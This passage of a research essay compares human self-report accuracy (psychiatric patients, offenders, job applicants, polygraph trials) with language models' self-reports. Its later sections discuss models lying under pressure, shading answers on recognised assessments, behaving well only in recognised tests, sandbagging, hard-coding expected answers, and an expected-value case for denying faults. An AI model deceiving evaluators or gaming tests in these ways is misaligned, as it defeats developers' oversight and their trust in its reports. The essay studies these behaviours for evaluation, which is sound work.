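Peterson, Skeem and Manchak (2011) asked psychiatric inpatients how likely they were to harm themselves in the months after discharge. Skeem and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, report that the answers predicted self-harm with AUCs of .72 to .75. The answers also improved on the predictions of a depression measure and were about as accurate as suicide risk tools had been in other studies.

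Matching those tools is not a high standard. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tested four scales on 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm in England, 28% of which were followed by another within six months. The two best scales had AUCs of .71, and the other two did no better than guessing (.51 and .49). *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* examined 483 such visits and found that a new scale made from the best individual items had an AUC of only .56. No item did better than the clinicians' estimates.

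People's past behaviour may still be a better guide than their own forecasts. Among 64 adolescents with a history of suicidal or self-injurious thoughts and behaviour, forecasts were related to what happened over the next six months. Adding the forecasts to the past year's history did not improve prediction, though adding the history to the forecasts did. Self-prediction may have looked more useful in Peterson and colleagues' study because it was compared with depression scores, which are weaker predictors than a record of the same behaviour.

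### Suicide

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 results on whether people who express suicidal thoughts go on to die by suicide. People who expressed such thoughts had about 3.4 times the odds of suicide of those who didn't. But only 41% of people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts (the sensitivity), while 86% of people who didn't die by suicide had not expressed them (the specificity). Among current and former psychiatric patients, the sensitivity was 46% and the specificity 81%.

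Of the people who expressed suicidal thoughts, 3.9% in psychiatric samples and 0.3% in other samples later died by suicide (the positive predictive value). Results varied greatly between studies, so these averages are only a rough guide for any one clinic. Most of the studies recorded suicidal thoughts rather than predictions, and a person can think about suicide without expecting to attempt it.

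Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the files of 76 patients who had killed themselves in hospital or soon after discharge. Of these patients, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts in their last recorded communication on the subject. In the week before they died, 79% had been severely anxious or agitated, which staff could observe without relying on what the patients said.

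This doesn't show that denying suicidal thoughts is a danger sign, because Busch and colleagues had no comparison group, and most inpatients who survive may also deny such thoughts. Hospitals also watch patients who admit to suicidal thoughts more closely, which may save some of them and so raise the share of patients who denied them among those who die. Some of the 78% may have been hiding a plan, and others may have told the truth and become suicidal a few hours later, but the two groups can't be told apart from the files.

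In *Measuring the Suicidal Mind*, Nock and colleagues (2010) tried to predict suicide attempts without relying on what patients were willing to say. They gave 157 people at a psychiatric emergency department a timed task that involved sorting words about death, life, "me" and "not me". Someone who sorts faster when "death" and "me" share a key is thought to associate the two more strongly. Patients with the stronger association had about six times the odds of attempting suicide in the next six months. The task predicted attempts better than depression, past attempts, or the patients' and clinicians' own forecasts did.

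Few of these patients made an attempt during the follow-up, so the sixfold figure is imprecise. Some later studies found a similar but weaker link, and others found little predictive value. The task is still a research measure, and clinicians can't use it to determine whether a particular patient's denial is true.

### Why an admission tells more than a denial

A patient's answer changes the estimated odds of the behaviour, meaning the number of patients who will do it for each one who won't. A warning multiplies the odds by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), and a denial divides them by specificity/(1 − sensitivity). The larger the multiplier or divisor, the more the answer should change an evaluator's estimate.

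The table applies this to 10,000 people in each of three groups. The first two groups use Lockertsen and colleagues' figures for violence on the ward, which count "don't know" and a refusal to answer as warnings. The suicide column is an illustration that combines McHugh and colleagues' accuracy figures for psychiatric patients with the 0.5% suicide rate in the six months after the English hospital visits. There, a warning means expressing suicidal thoughts.

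| | Violence, women | Violence, men | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11.0% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 40% | 46% |
| Specificity | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| People who give a warning | 1,673 | 2,436 | 1,914 |
| Share of these who go on to act | 36% | 36% | 1.2% |
| People who deny the risk | 8,327 | 7,564 | 8,086 |
| Share of these who go on to act | 5.9% | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| A warning multiplies the odds by | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
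| A denial divides the odds by | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

For example, 1,100 of the 10,000 women become violent, and 55% of them (605) give a warning. Of the other 8,900 women, 12% (1,068) also give a warning. Of the 1,673 women who give a warning, 605 (36%) become violent.

In every column, a warning changes the odds more than a denial does. Among men, a denial lowers the estimated risk of violence only from 21.8% to 17.3%, and 60% of the men who become violent had denied that they would. But nearly two-thirds of people who warn of violence don't become violent, and about 99% of those who warn of suicide don't die by suicide.

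This pattern depends on how readily people give warnings. A warning is more informative than a denial whenever sensitivity is closer to 50% than specificity is, which tends to happen when only a minority give warnings. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule, one of the two better scales in the English study, has the opposite pattern. It flags 98% of those who will harm themselves again but also 85% of those who won't, so being flagged multiplies the odds of further self-harm by only about 1.15. Being cleared divides those odds by about 7.5, but the rule clears few people.

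Language models' denials can be even less informative than those in the table. Every model in Blandfort and Pawar's study denied that it would use the forbidden tool, including those that later used it. When all the answers are denials, the sensitivity is 0% and the specificity is 100%, so a denial should not change an evaluator's estimate of the odds that a model will use the tool.

A model's admission that it is dangerous deserves a follow-up test, but it isn't necessarily as informative as a patient's. Patients have little to gain from calling themselves dangerous, so few do so without a reason. A model may do so because of a suggestive question or its training. For example, the models that Shenoy and colleagues trained to report their habits also reported habits they didn't have. To judge how informative an admission is, an evaluator needs to know how often well-behaved models make the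 same one.

### Conditions that helped the patients

Skeem and colleagues doubt that a stranger who simply asked patients to predict their violence would get accurate answers. Their interviewers first discussed real incidents, so that patients would think of violence as something specific that could happen to them rather than an abstract bad thing they would avoid. Most patients had a history to draw on, and 80% had been arrested before. A model has no such history unless it is given logs of its earlier behaviour.

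The question specified a defined act and a two-month period. Developers can define the act just as clearly, but "the next two months" means little for a model that may have millions of conversations in that time. A better equivalent is to ask how often the model would do the act per hundred conversations of a stated kind.

The wording may also have helped. Asking how concerned a therapist should be prompts patients to estimate a risk rather than promise not to be violent, as they might if asked "Will you be violent?" Asking a model how concerned its developer should be about a particular behaviour might similarly produce fewer flat denials, but none of the studies of models covered so far has tried this.

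Confidentiality is the hardest condition to reproduce with AI models. The patients spoke privately to researchers, and Skeem and colleagues leave open whether patients would have been as frank if a high rating could have kept them in hospital longer. Developers usually question a model so that they can act on its answers, for example by retraining it or delaying its release.

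## When people have reason to misreport

Skeem and colleagues' patients had little to lose by being frank, but a frank prisoner may be denied parole and a frank job applicant may be turned down. Prisoners and applicants therefore have a motive for impression management, deliberately shaping their answers to look good to whoever will read them.

Impression management lowers people's scores on a risk questionnaire, but it doesn't necessarily make the scores worse at predicting behaviour. Whether it does depends on who understates their risk the most. Suppose five prisoners fill in a questionnaire scored from 0 (lowest risk) to 20, and two of them, Carl and Ed, later reoffend.

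| Prisoner | Reoffends | Honest score | Everyone shades by 3 points | The riskiest shade most | Only those who won't reoffend shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | No | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | No | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Carl | Yes | 12 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Dan | No | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Ed | Yes | 18 | 15 | 5 | 18 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

There are six ways to pair a man who reoffends with one who doesn't. If everyone answers honestly, the reoffender scores higher in five of them, which gives an AUC of .83. If everyone lowers his score by 3 points, the order and the AUC stay the same. If the riskiest men understate their risk the most, Ed lowers his score by 13 points and drops below Ben and Dan, and the questionnaire does no better than guessing. If only the men who won't reoffend understate their risk, the questionnaire ranks the men better than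 it would with honest answers.

Even if everyone shades their answers by the same amount, a fixed cut-off can misclassify people. If 10 points counts as high risk, the prison would flag Carl when he answers honestly but miss him when he takes off 3 points. The prison could fix this by lowering the cut-off to 7, but only if it knew how much people shade. If all five denied everything, they would all score 0 and the prison could not rank them.

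### Offenders who want to look good

Researchers often measure impression management in offenders with the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Half of its 40 items measure impression management with claims of unlikely virtue, such as "I always obey laws, even if I'm unlikely to get caught." The other half measure self-deception, meaning flattering beliefs that a person sincerely holds.

Mills and colleagues gave this inventory and the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ) to 124 men in Canadian federal prisons whom psychologists were assessing for release. The SAQ predicted reoffending even though some men were presenting themselves favourably. Men who made fewer claims to virtue scored as higher risk on both the SAQ and an actuarial tool, and were more likely to reoffend. The inventory also improved the prediction of violent reoffending. This pattern resembles the last column of the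 table, where the safer men shade their answers most.

In *An Investigation Into the Relationship Between Socially Desirable Responding and Offender Self-Report*, Mills and Kroner (2005) found that offenders who scored high on impression management reported fewer antisocial attitudes and were also at lower risk according to objective ratings.

One explanation is that the inventory partly measures self-control and respect for convention. A man who tries to seem law-abiding cares what other people think, and that may also help keep him out of prison, while a hardened offender may see no reason to pretend.

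*Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures* (Hildebrand, Wibbelink and Verschuere, 2018) describes a much larger study that complicates this picture. Davis, Thake and Weekes studied 11,370 offenders and found that those who scored high on impression management expressed fewer antisocial attitudes but were more likely to be in prison for crimes such as homicide or incest. They conclude that these men want others to think they are nicer than they are.

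The two findings can both be right, because the seriousness of a crime is a poor predictor of reoffending. Someone who has committed a serious crime may have a strong reason to make a good impression and still be fairly unlikely to reoffend.

### Answers for research and answers for release

It isn't clear how much the 124 men thought they had to gain by misreporting. They were being assessed for release, but they had volunteered for the study and may not have expected their answers to affect the assessment.

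Loza, Loza Fanous and Heseltine (2007), in *The myth of offenders' deception on self-report measure predicting recidivism*, tested whether the stakes affect people's answers. They first compared 429 volunteers who completed the SAQ for research with 75 offenders who completed it as part of an assessment for early release. In a second study, 106 people completed it twice, once after being told their answers were for research and once after being told their answers would affect decisions about release. The researchers concluded from both studies that the SAQ isn't vulnerable to deception.

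The two groups in the first study weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in their real level of risk. In the second, participants may have doubted that answers given in an experiment would affect their release, or may have repeated their earlier answers. Both studies compared only the answers themselves, and didn't test whether answers given for release predicted reoffending as well as answers given for research. Loza also developed the questionnaire.

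Hildebrand and colleagues combined 19 articles that compared offenders' scores on the inventory with their answers to questionnaires about risk factors such as aggression and criminal attitudes. The table shows the average correlation between impression management and self-reported risk. A negative correlation means that people who claimed more virtue tended to report less risk.

| What offenders had to gain | Number of studies | Correlation |
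|---|---|---|
| Nothing (research only) | 10 | −.16 |
| Possibly something | 4 | −.06 |
| Something definite, such as parole | 2 | −.35 |

The correlation was stronger when offenders had something definite to gain, which suggests that some of them were deliberately distorting their answers. If the inventory measured only a stable personality trait, the correlation shouldn't depend on the stakes. However, only two studies had clear incentives, and the correlation doesn't rise steadily with the stakes. The results also don't show whether the questionnaires became worse at predicting reoffending.

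The type of question mattered too. Impression management correlated −.32 with self-reported antisocial personality traits, such as aggression, but only −.12 with criminal attitudes. Hildebrand and colleagues suggest that the trait questions make the desirable answer more obvious. For example, a prisoner can easily guess how a parole board would like him to respond to "If somebody hits me, I hit back."

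In *Do offenders lie* (2014), the Correctional Service of Canada concludes that socially desirable answering "is not of great concern" in forensic settings. This goes further than the paper's evidence, which comes from a small group of researchers studying men in Canadian federal prisons. The Service also relies on self-report for much of its own information. *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy* (Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson, 2015) found that jail detainees who tried to present themselves favourably on psychopathy questionnaires were generally able to do so.

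### Why lie scales correct scores poorly

Some questionnaires include a scale for detecting lies, but using it to correct the other answers rarely improves predictions about offenders. Such a correction would, for example, add points to the risk score of someone who claims never to have told a lie. Hildebrand and colleagues cite a 2016 study of child molesters by Stevens, Tan and Grace, in which several methods of correction made almost no difference to how well self-reports predicted reoffending. In a 2006 study of 172 violent offenders, Mills and Kroner removed the effect of impression management from self-reported criminal attitudes. This weakened the link between those attitudes and reoffending slightly, but not significantly.

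The arithmetic shows why. Let a be the correlation between self-reported risk and reoffending, b the correlation between self-reported risk and the lie scale, and c the correlation between the lie scale and reoffending. After correction, the self-report correlates with reoffending at (a − bc)/√(1 − b²). Suppose a is .30 and b is −.35, the figure from the two studies with clear incentives. The value of correction then depends on c:

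| Offenders with high lie-scale scores | Value of c | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend more often | +.15 | .38 |
| Reoffend about as often as others | 0 | .32 |
| Reoffend less often | −.15 | .26 |

Correcting questionnaire answers with a lie scale is useful if the riskiest people lie most. In the research on offenders, people who score high on the lie scale tend to reoffend less, so the correction removes some of the information that made the questionnaire predictive. It also penalises people who really are as well behaved as they claim.

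Lying could still make people's answers less predictive even if correcting for lie-scale scores doesn't improve prediction, because the scale may be poor at identifying liars. Much of the reassuring evidence about offenders has this weakness, because it uses the same kind of scale to measure impression management. A better test compares answers that people give when they have something to gain with answers they give when they don't, and checks how well each set predicts behaviour. Research on job applicants has done this on a large scale.

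### Job applicants

In 1996, Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Angelika Reiss argued that social desirability was a "red herring" in hiring, because correcting personality scores for it barely changed how well the scores predicted job performance. The view remains influential among companies that sell personality tests. Writing as the head of one such company in *Can You Fake a Personality Test?*, Akhtar accepts that applicants inflate their answers but says this affects prediction less than critics assume.

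Applicants inflate their answers. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which the same people took a personality test both as applicants and when little was at stake. Conscientiousness scores were .59 of a standard deviation higher on average when people were applicants, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). That would move someone from the middle of the honest distribution to about the 72nd percentile.

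Real job applicants exaggerate less than people told to fake in experiments. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, found smaller score differences between applicants and non-applicants than an earlier review had found between people told to fake and people told to be honest. Applicants may fear being caught exaggerating, or may not know which answers the employer wants. The differences between applicants and non-applicants were larger on tests that measured the Big Five traits directly than on those that measured them indirectly.

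An average rise doesn't show that prediction suffers, because everyone might have shaded by the same amount. Two later reviews compared predictions directly:

| Review and comparison | Correlation with performance, low stakes | Correlation with performance, high stakes | Share of the correlation that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues, separate studies | .17 | .13 | 76% |
| Loy and colleagues, matched studies | .27 | .12 | 44% |
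| Speer and colleagues, 80 matched pairs of samples | not given | .05 to .08 lower | 64–72% |

Most of the low-stakes tests reviewed in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) were taken by people who already had the job. Employees differ from applicants in other ways too, so the comparison between separate studies is less reliable than the matched one. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) found that tests lost predictive value both among people told to fake and among real applicants, including when managers rated job performance. Its estimate is probably the safer guide, and it suggests that personality tests lose around a third of their predictive value when the stakes are high.

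A loss of that size implies that people exaggerate by very different amounts. If the amount were unrelated to both the trait and job performance, it would act as random error and multiply the correlation by 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the spread of the exaggeration divided by the spread of honest scores. Reducing the correlation to 68% of its honest value would require an s of about 1.1, meaning that people would differ more in how much they exaggerated than in the trait itself. Less variation would be enough if the least conscientious people exaggerated most, which seems plausible because they have the most room to do so.

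Self-reports still have some predictive value when people have reason to misreport, as Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) also conclude in their review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*. One reason may be that faking well takes some of the skills that jobs require. ITB Academic Tests notes that an applicant has to work out what the employer expects and be willing to adapt. As with the offenders who cared about seeming law-abiding, the assessor may learn something from how applicants shade their answers.

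These results cast doubt on the reassuring findings about offenders. Researchers who study hiring also found that correcting for social desirability made little difference, but direct comparisons later showed a substantial loss of predictive accuracy. No comparison of similar size exists for offenders, so nobody knows whether their questionnaires lose as much accuracy when release depends on the answers.

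### Arrestees and urine tests

Drug use is one of the few sensitive behaviours that researchers can check soon after asking about it. The Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme, a US government survey, interviewed people in jail shortly after arrest and tested their urine. *Accuracy of self-reported drug use among offenders* (Peters, Kremling and Hunt, 2015) compared the interview answers with the test results for arrestees at ten jails between 2007 and 2010. Arrestees' reports of any drug use in the past 72 hours agreed only moderately with the tests (kappa = .52).

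Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. For example, if half of the arrestees tested positive and half admitted recent use, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. A kappa of .52 would then mean that 76% of the arrestees gave answers that matched their test results.

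An honest report can still conflict with a urine test. Some drugs stay in urine for longer than three days, so a person can truthfully deny recent use and still test positive. People may also not know exactly what they took.

Honesty varied with the drug. Peters and colleagues found that people who tested positive for marijuana or methamphetamine answered more accurately. People seem to have been less willing to admit using cocaine. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that in 2008, depending on the place, 7–23% of arrestees admitted using crack in the past 30 days, while 17–44% tested positive for cocaine, which indicates use in the past few days. The figures aren't directly comparable, because cocaine comes in forms other than crack. But the question covered a much longer period than the test, so honest answers should have produced the higher range if both had covered the same drug.

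This looks more like selective than uniform misreporting. Ranking arrestees by their answers would underrate cocaine users in particular, and adding the same number of points to everyone's score wouldn't correct that.

### Sexual offenders and the polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while someone answers questions, on the theory that lying causes physical arousal. Between 2009 and 2011, probation services in part of England tested a rule requiring sexual offenders to take polygraph tests after leaving prison. *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) compared 332 of these offenders with 303 under ordinary supervision elsewhere. Every three months, researchers phoned the supervising officers and asked what the offenders had disclosed that affected their risk or treatment.

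| | Polygraph group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one relevant disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Average number of disclosures | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average during ordinary supervision | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Average during polygraph sessions | 1.49 | no sessions |
| Returned to prison | 70 people | 42 people |

The offenders had good reason to keep quiet, since admitting to a breach of their licence conditions could send them back to prison. A failed polygraph test could not do so by itself. Even so, about two-thirds of the disclosures in polygraph sessions came during the interview before the test. The prospect of the test was evidently enough to prompt many of these disclosures.

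The difference may not be entirely due to the polygraph. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and the comparison group had no equivalent extra interview where they could disclose things. The polygraph group had also spent longer in the community, though allowing for this didn't remove the difference in the number of disclosures. Both groups' disclosures were about equally serious, so the test seems to have increased the number of disclosures but not their seriousness. Rhodes (2020), in *Revealing info on polygraphs*, reports that a later two-year study for British police chiefs also found more disclosures, with both voluntary and mandatory tests.

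In 2003, the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, and that tests used for general screening are probably less accurate. In the English trial, 28.6% of offenders failed their first test. Gannon and colleagues take this to mean that just under a third had withheld something relevant, but that assumes the results were correct. Suppose 15% were hiding something and the test correctly classified 80% of liars and 80% of honest people. Then 29% of the group would fail, and most of them would be honest (17% of the group, compared with 12% who were lying).

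Supporters can reply that the disclosures are useful even if the test is inaccurate, but the disclosures depend on people believing the test works. If offenders learn that it often misses lies or accuses honest people, they have less reason to confess beforehand.

More disclosure also doesn't necessarily mean less crime. Gannon and colleagues describe a US study that matched offenders who took polygraph tests with similar offenders who didn't. Over five years, the researchers found no meaningful difference in sexual reoffending, though the polygraph group committed fewer violent offences (2.9% against 11.5%). Offenders took a test only once every 22 months on average, so the study is weak evidence about more frequent testing.

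### What makes people more candid

Some methods make it easier for people to answer honestly. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed research on sensitive survey questions in 2007 and found that people admit to more drug use and other embarrassing behaviour when they fill in a form or use a computer than when they tell an interviewer, because they don't have to face the interviewer's reaction. Promises of confidentiality also help when the topic is sensitive, but generally only a little, and only if people believe them.

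Privacy doesn't always get people to answer truthfully. In the US national household survey on drug use, people enter their answers to sensitive questions on a computer, but the Department of Justice suggests that truthfulness in that survey may be near 20%. The department gave this figure while describing the advantages of its own survey of arrestees, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication.

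Other methods make lying seem pointless. In the "bogus pipeline", researchers connect people to a fake machine, convince them it can read their true attitudes, and then ask for those attitudes. In a 1993 review of twenty years of such experiments, Neal Roese and David Jamieson found that people reliably gave less flattering answers when they believed the machine would expose a lie. The method requires deceiving people, which limits its use outside research.

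The English polygraph trial gives an idea of how large such an effect can be when people have a lot to lose. The odds that an offender would disclose something relevant were about three times as high in the polygraph group. An earlier voluntary trial found odds 14 times as high, but its groups were less well matched, and offenders who volunteer may be more willing to talk.

Employers can't offer applicants anonymity, so some warn them that the test can detect faking or that exaggeration will have consequences. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) notes that such warnings vary in effectiveness. Other employers use forced-choice questions, which make the best answer harder to guess by asking applicants to choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I am organised" and "I am kind to colleagues".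 Dunlop and colleagues caution that many of these methods have practical or statistical drawbacks.

### When self-report fails

Self-reports are least trustworthy when the answer has serious consequences, the reader knows who gave it, the desirable answer is obvious, and nobody can check it. Psychiatric inpatients asked about suicidal thoughts can be in this position, because reporting such thoughts may keep them in hospital and nobody else can observe what they are thinking.

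The evidence is strongest for the effect of high stakes, because researchers have compared applicants' answers with answers people gave when they had less to gain. The evidence on obvious answers is more indirect. Applicants inflate direct personality questions more than indirect ones, and offenders' impression management correlates more strongly with their answers about aggression than with those about criminal attitudes.

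Removing even one condition may preserve much of a questionnaire's value. Prisoners who complete the SAQ are identifiable and may have a lot to gain, but many of its questions concern their past, and Mills and colleagues checked the men's answers against their criminal records. A prisoner who knows the assessor has his file gains little by denying a conviction, though he can more safely deny that he still wants revenge on someone. Low stakes may also have helped the questionnaires in Walters's review, if offenders completed them only for research.

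Parole boards can ask about specific events rather than virtues, and tell prisoners beforehand which answers they will check, though they can't lower the stakes or let prisoners answer anonymously. If they also record how often the checked answers are false, they can estimate how much prisoners misreport. But they can't assume that a prisoner who is honest about checkable facts is equally honest about his intentions, because he has little to lose by admitting what is already in the file.

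## When models have reason to misreport

A prisoner may understate his temper because he wants to be released. A language model has a comparable reason to misreport only if false answers about itself are rewarded more than true ones.

Training can reward misreporting even if the model has no information about what its answers lead to. If raters prefer "I would never mislead you" to "I mislead users in about 5% of conversations", they teach the model, perhaps unintentionally, to write reassuring sentences whether or not they are true.

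A model that reasons about its situation may also have an incentive in the ordinary sense, because it can consider the consequences of its answer. Admitting a fault might prompt its developer to retrain it or delay its release. Suppose that, compared with admitting the fault, a successful denial leaves the model better off by G and an exposed denial leaves it worse off by L. If the chance of exposure is p, denial has the better expected result when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If L is three times G, denial is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below 25%.

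That calculation depends on the model acting on its preferences about what happens to it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they preferred, so a model that says it would rather avoid retraining won't necessarily lie to prevent it.

### Errors, habits and lies

A false self-report can be an honest error, a reassuring answer given out of trained habit, or a strategic lie. It is a strategic lie only if the model has information that contradicts its answer and gives the answer anyway because of the consequences it expects.

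Evaluators can try to separate honest error, strategic lying and habit by changing one thing at a time. Showing a model its own record should correct an honest error. Lowering the stakes should reduce strategic lying but not honest error. A habit may persist after either change.

A model's answers can look strategic even when they come from habit. Models learn from many job interviews and application forms in which the writer is trying to make a good impression, so a model may answer more favourably whenever a question resembles an assessment, without expecting to gain anything. A change in its answers when the stakes change is good evidence of lying only if the model also has the true answer, which it might show by giving that answer when it is not under pressure. Habit alone could explain the more flattering predictions that Blandfort and Pawar got by asking about "you".

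### Questionnaires that models recognise

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that models describe themselves more favourably when they can tell they are being assessed. The researchers used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items the model saw at once, starting a new conversation for each batch. Twenty items together are obviously from a personality test, which is hard to tell from a single item.

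When GPT-4 was given twenty items at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. A shift of that size would move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile. Larger or newer models tended to shift more. The table gives the average shift, in human standard deviations, when models were given ten items at once instead of one.

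| Developer | Older or smaller model | Newer or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: 0.18 | Llama 3: 0.98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 0.48 | GPT-4: 1.06 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 0.29 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.62 |

GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together did, so prompt length can't fully explain the shift. Reversing the wording of the items cut the shift by more than half, which suggests that a tendency to agree with statements may account for part of it.

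The answers to single items weren't necessarily the honest ones. GPT-4's averages for the five traits lay between 2.87 and 3.64 on a five-point scale, so it may have stayed near the middle when it had little to go on. Salecha and colleagues didn't check either set of answers against behaviour. Contreras did check his, and asked every item in a fresh conversation, which should have limited this kind of shift, but his models' self-descriptions still hardly matched what raters saw.

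These are old models, but later studies have found similar shifts. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) gave four OpenAI models questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle, with the items presented either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when given the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But it reported more drinking when given the whole alcohol questionnaire.

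O'Malley's models answered as a random member of the public, so a bad score would have reflected on an imaginary person. This makes self-protection an unlikely motive and a learned association more plausible. O'Malley also points out that seeing the items together could change the answers for reasons unrelated to recognising an assessment. For instance, a longer prompt might push the model towards a more clinical style.

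Models can make their answers more flattering when asked to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented characters with known personalities. The models answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' answers shifted significantly in the desirable direction on each of five traits (45 comparisons). When the models instead had to choose which of two equally desirable statements better fitted the character, only four of the 45 comparisons showed a significant shift.

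The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the personalities the researchers had assigned, though most correlations stayed above .50. It also collected half as many answers, which may explain some of the loss. An evaluator who expects models to shade their answers could reasonably use the paired format. But Mahajan and colleagues found that forcing a model to choose can make it look inconsistent when it has no real preference, and Okada and colleagues didn't test whether the paired answers predict what a model does.

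### What models state under pressure

Showing that a model is lying requires knowing what it would otherwise say is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for lying by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. It counts an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

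For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers asked the model a neutral factual question three times. If the question had a yes-or-no answer, they also asked two related questions to check whether the model's answers were consistent. They then put the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Another model extracted the factual claim from each reply, and the researchers compared the claims. They didn't count a reply as a lie if the model was evasive or had no consistent belief. If the model repeated something false that it believed, they counted it as inaccurate but honest.

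Lying was common in early 2025, with rates among ten prominent models ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) but less honest (−.60). Knowing more evidently didn't make models more honest, so the differences in honesty between them probably depend a lot on how developers trained them.

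Scores have since risen. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty scores are about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gets 95.3% when it reasons before answering. The score is the share of replies that aren't lies, so it includes evasive replies and cases where the model had no clear belief. Those make up roughly 25–35% of replies, depending on the model, so a model that scores 96% may state the truth only about 61–71% of the time.

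Models tell many of these lies because they are asked to. About half of the disinformation prompts, and 15–25% of most other kinds, are direct requests for the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. A model that writes a false press statement on request isn't protecting itself, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would hide its own faults from its developer.

In a follow-up test, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure on GPT-4o, for example by taking it out of its assigned role, and asked whether its replies in the main experiment had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had classed as honest or lying. The model evidently still had access to the true answer when it gave a false one. But it could reread its earlier reply and compare it with the true answer, so the result doesn't show that it could have predicted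 the lie.

They also asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest (returning a lost wallet with the cash inside) and some dishonest (falsifying a financial report). Models that preferred the honest outcomes more strongly lied less often on the benchmark. The correlation was −.52 in the weaker of two analyses, which makes this one of the better cases of stated preferences predicting how models rank. Training for honesty probably affects both the preferences and the lying, as common-cause coupling would suggest. The preferences are still useful for comparing models, but an evaluator can't use them to predict which situations will lead a particular model to lie.

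### Tests that models recognise

A model that knows it is being tested can distort both its self-report and the behavioural test used to check it. The behavioural test may last only minutes, and a model that recognises it can behave well throughout. By contrast, a job applicant can polish the answers on a personality test but must then do the job for months while a manager observes.

Take an imaginary model that misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations, can foresee this, and puts on its best behaviour whenever it recognises an assessment:

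| What the model recognises | Rate it predicts | Rate in the behavioural test | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the questionnaire nor the test | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The questionnaire only | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| The test only | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, an evaluator would rate the self-report as perfect even though it is worthless. If the model recognises only the test, its honest prediction looks like a false alarm. Comparing self-reports with test results can't reveal either problem, so the evaluator also needs evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

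Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model. Its assessment of whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that recognised such a test and deliberately did badly would look less capable than it was, much as a model that behaved well only in tests would look safer than it was.

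Developers mostly rely on evidence other than a model's answers about itself. Google's alignment assessment examines conduct such as cheating and overreach. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual way to oversee agents, which is to have another frontier model review their actions and the reasoning they write while planning.

That written reasoning is itself a form of unprompted self-report, as when a model writes "I'll just hard-code the expected answer" just before doing so. Such a statement can predict behaviour very well because, unlike an answer to a questionnaire, it concerns a particular act and comes moments before it. But this works only as long as models keep writing down what they plan to do, and AISI reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

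### Penalising what a model writes

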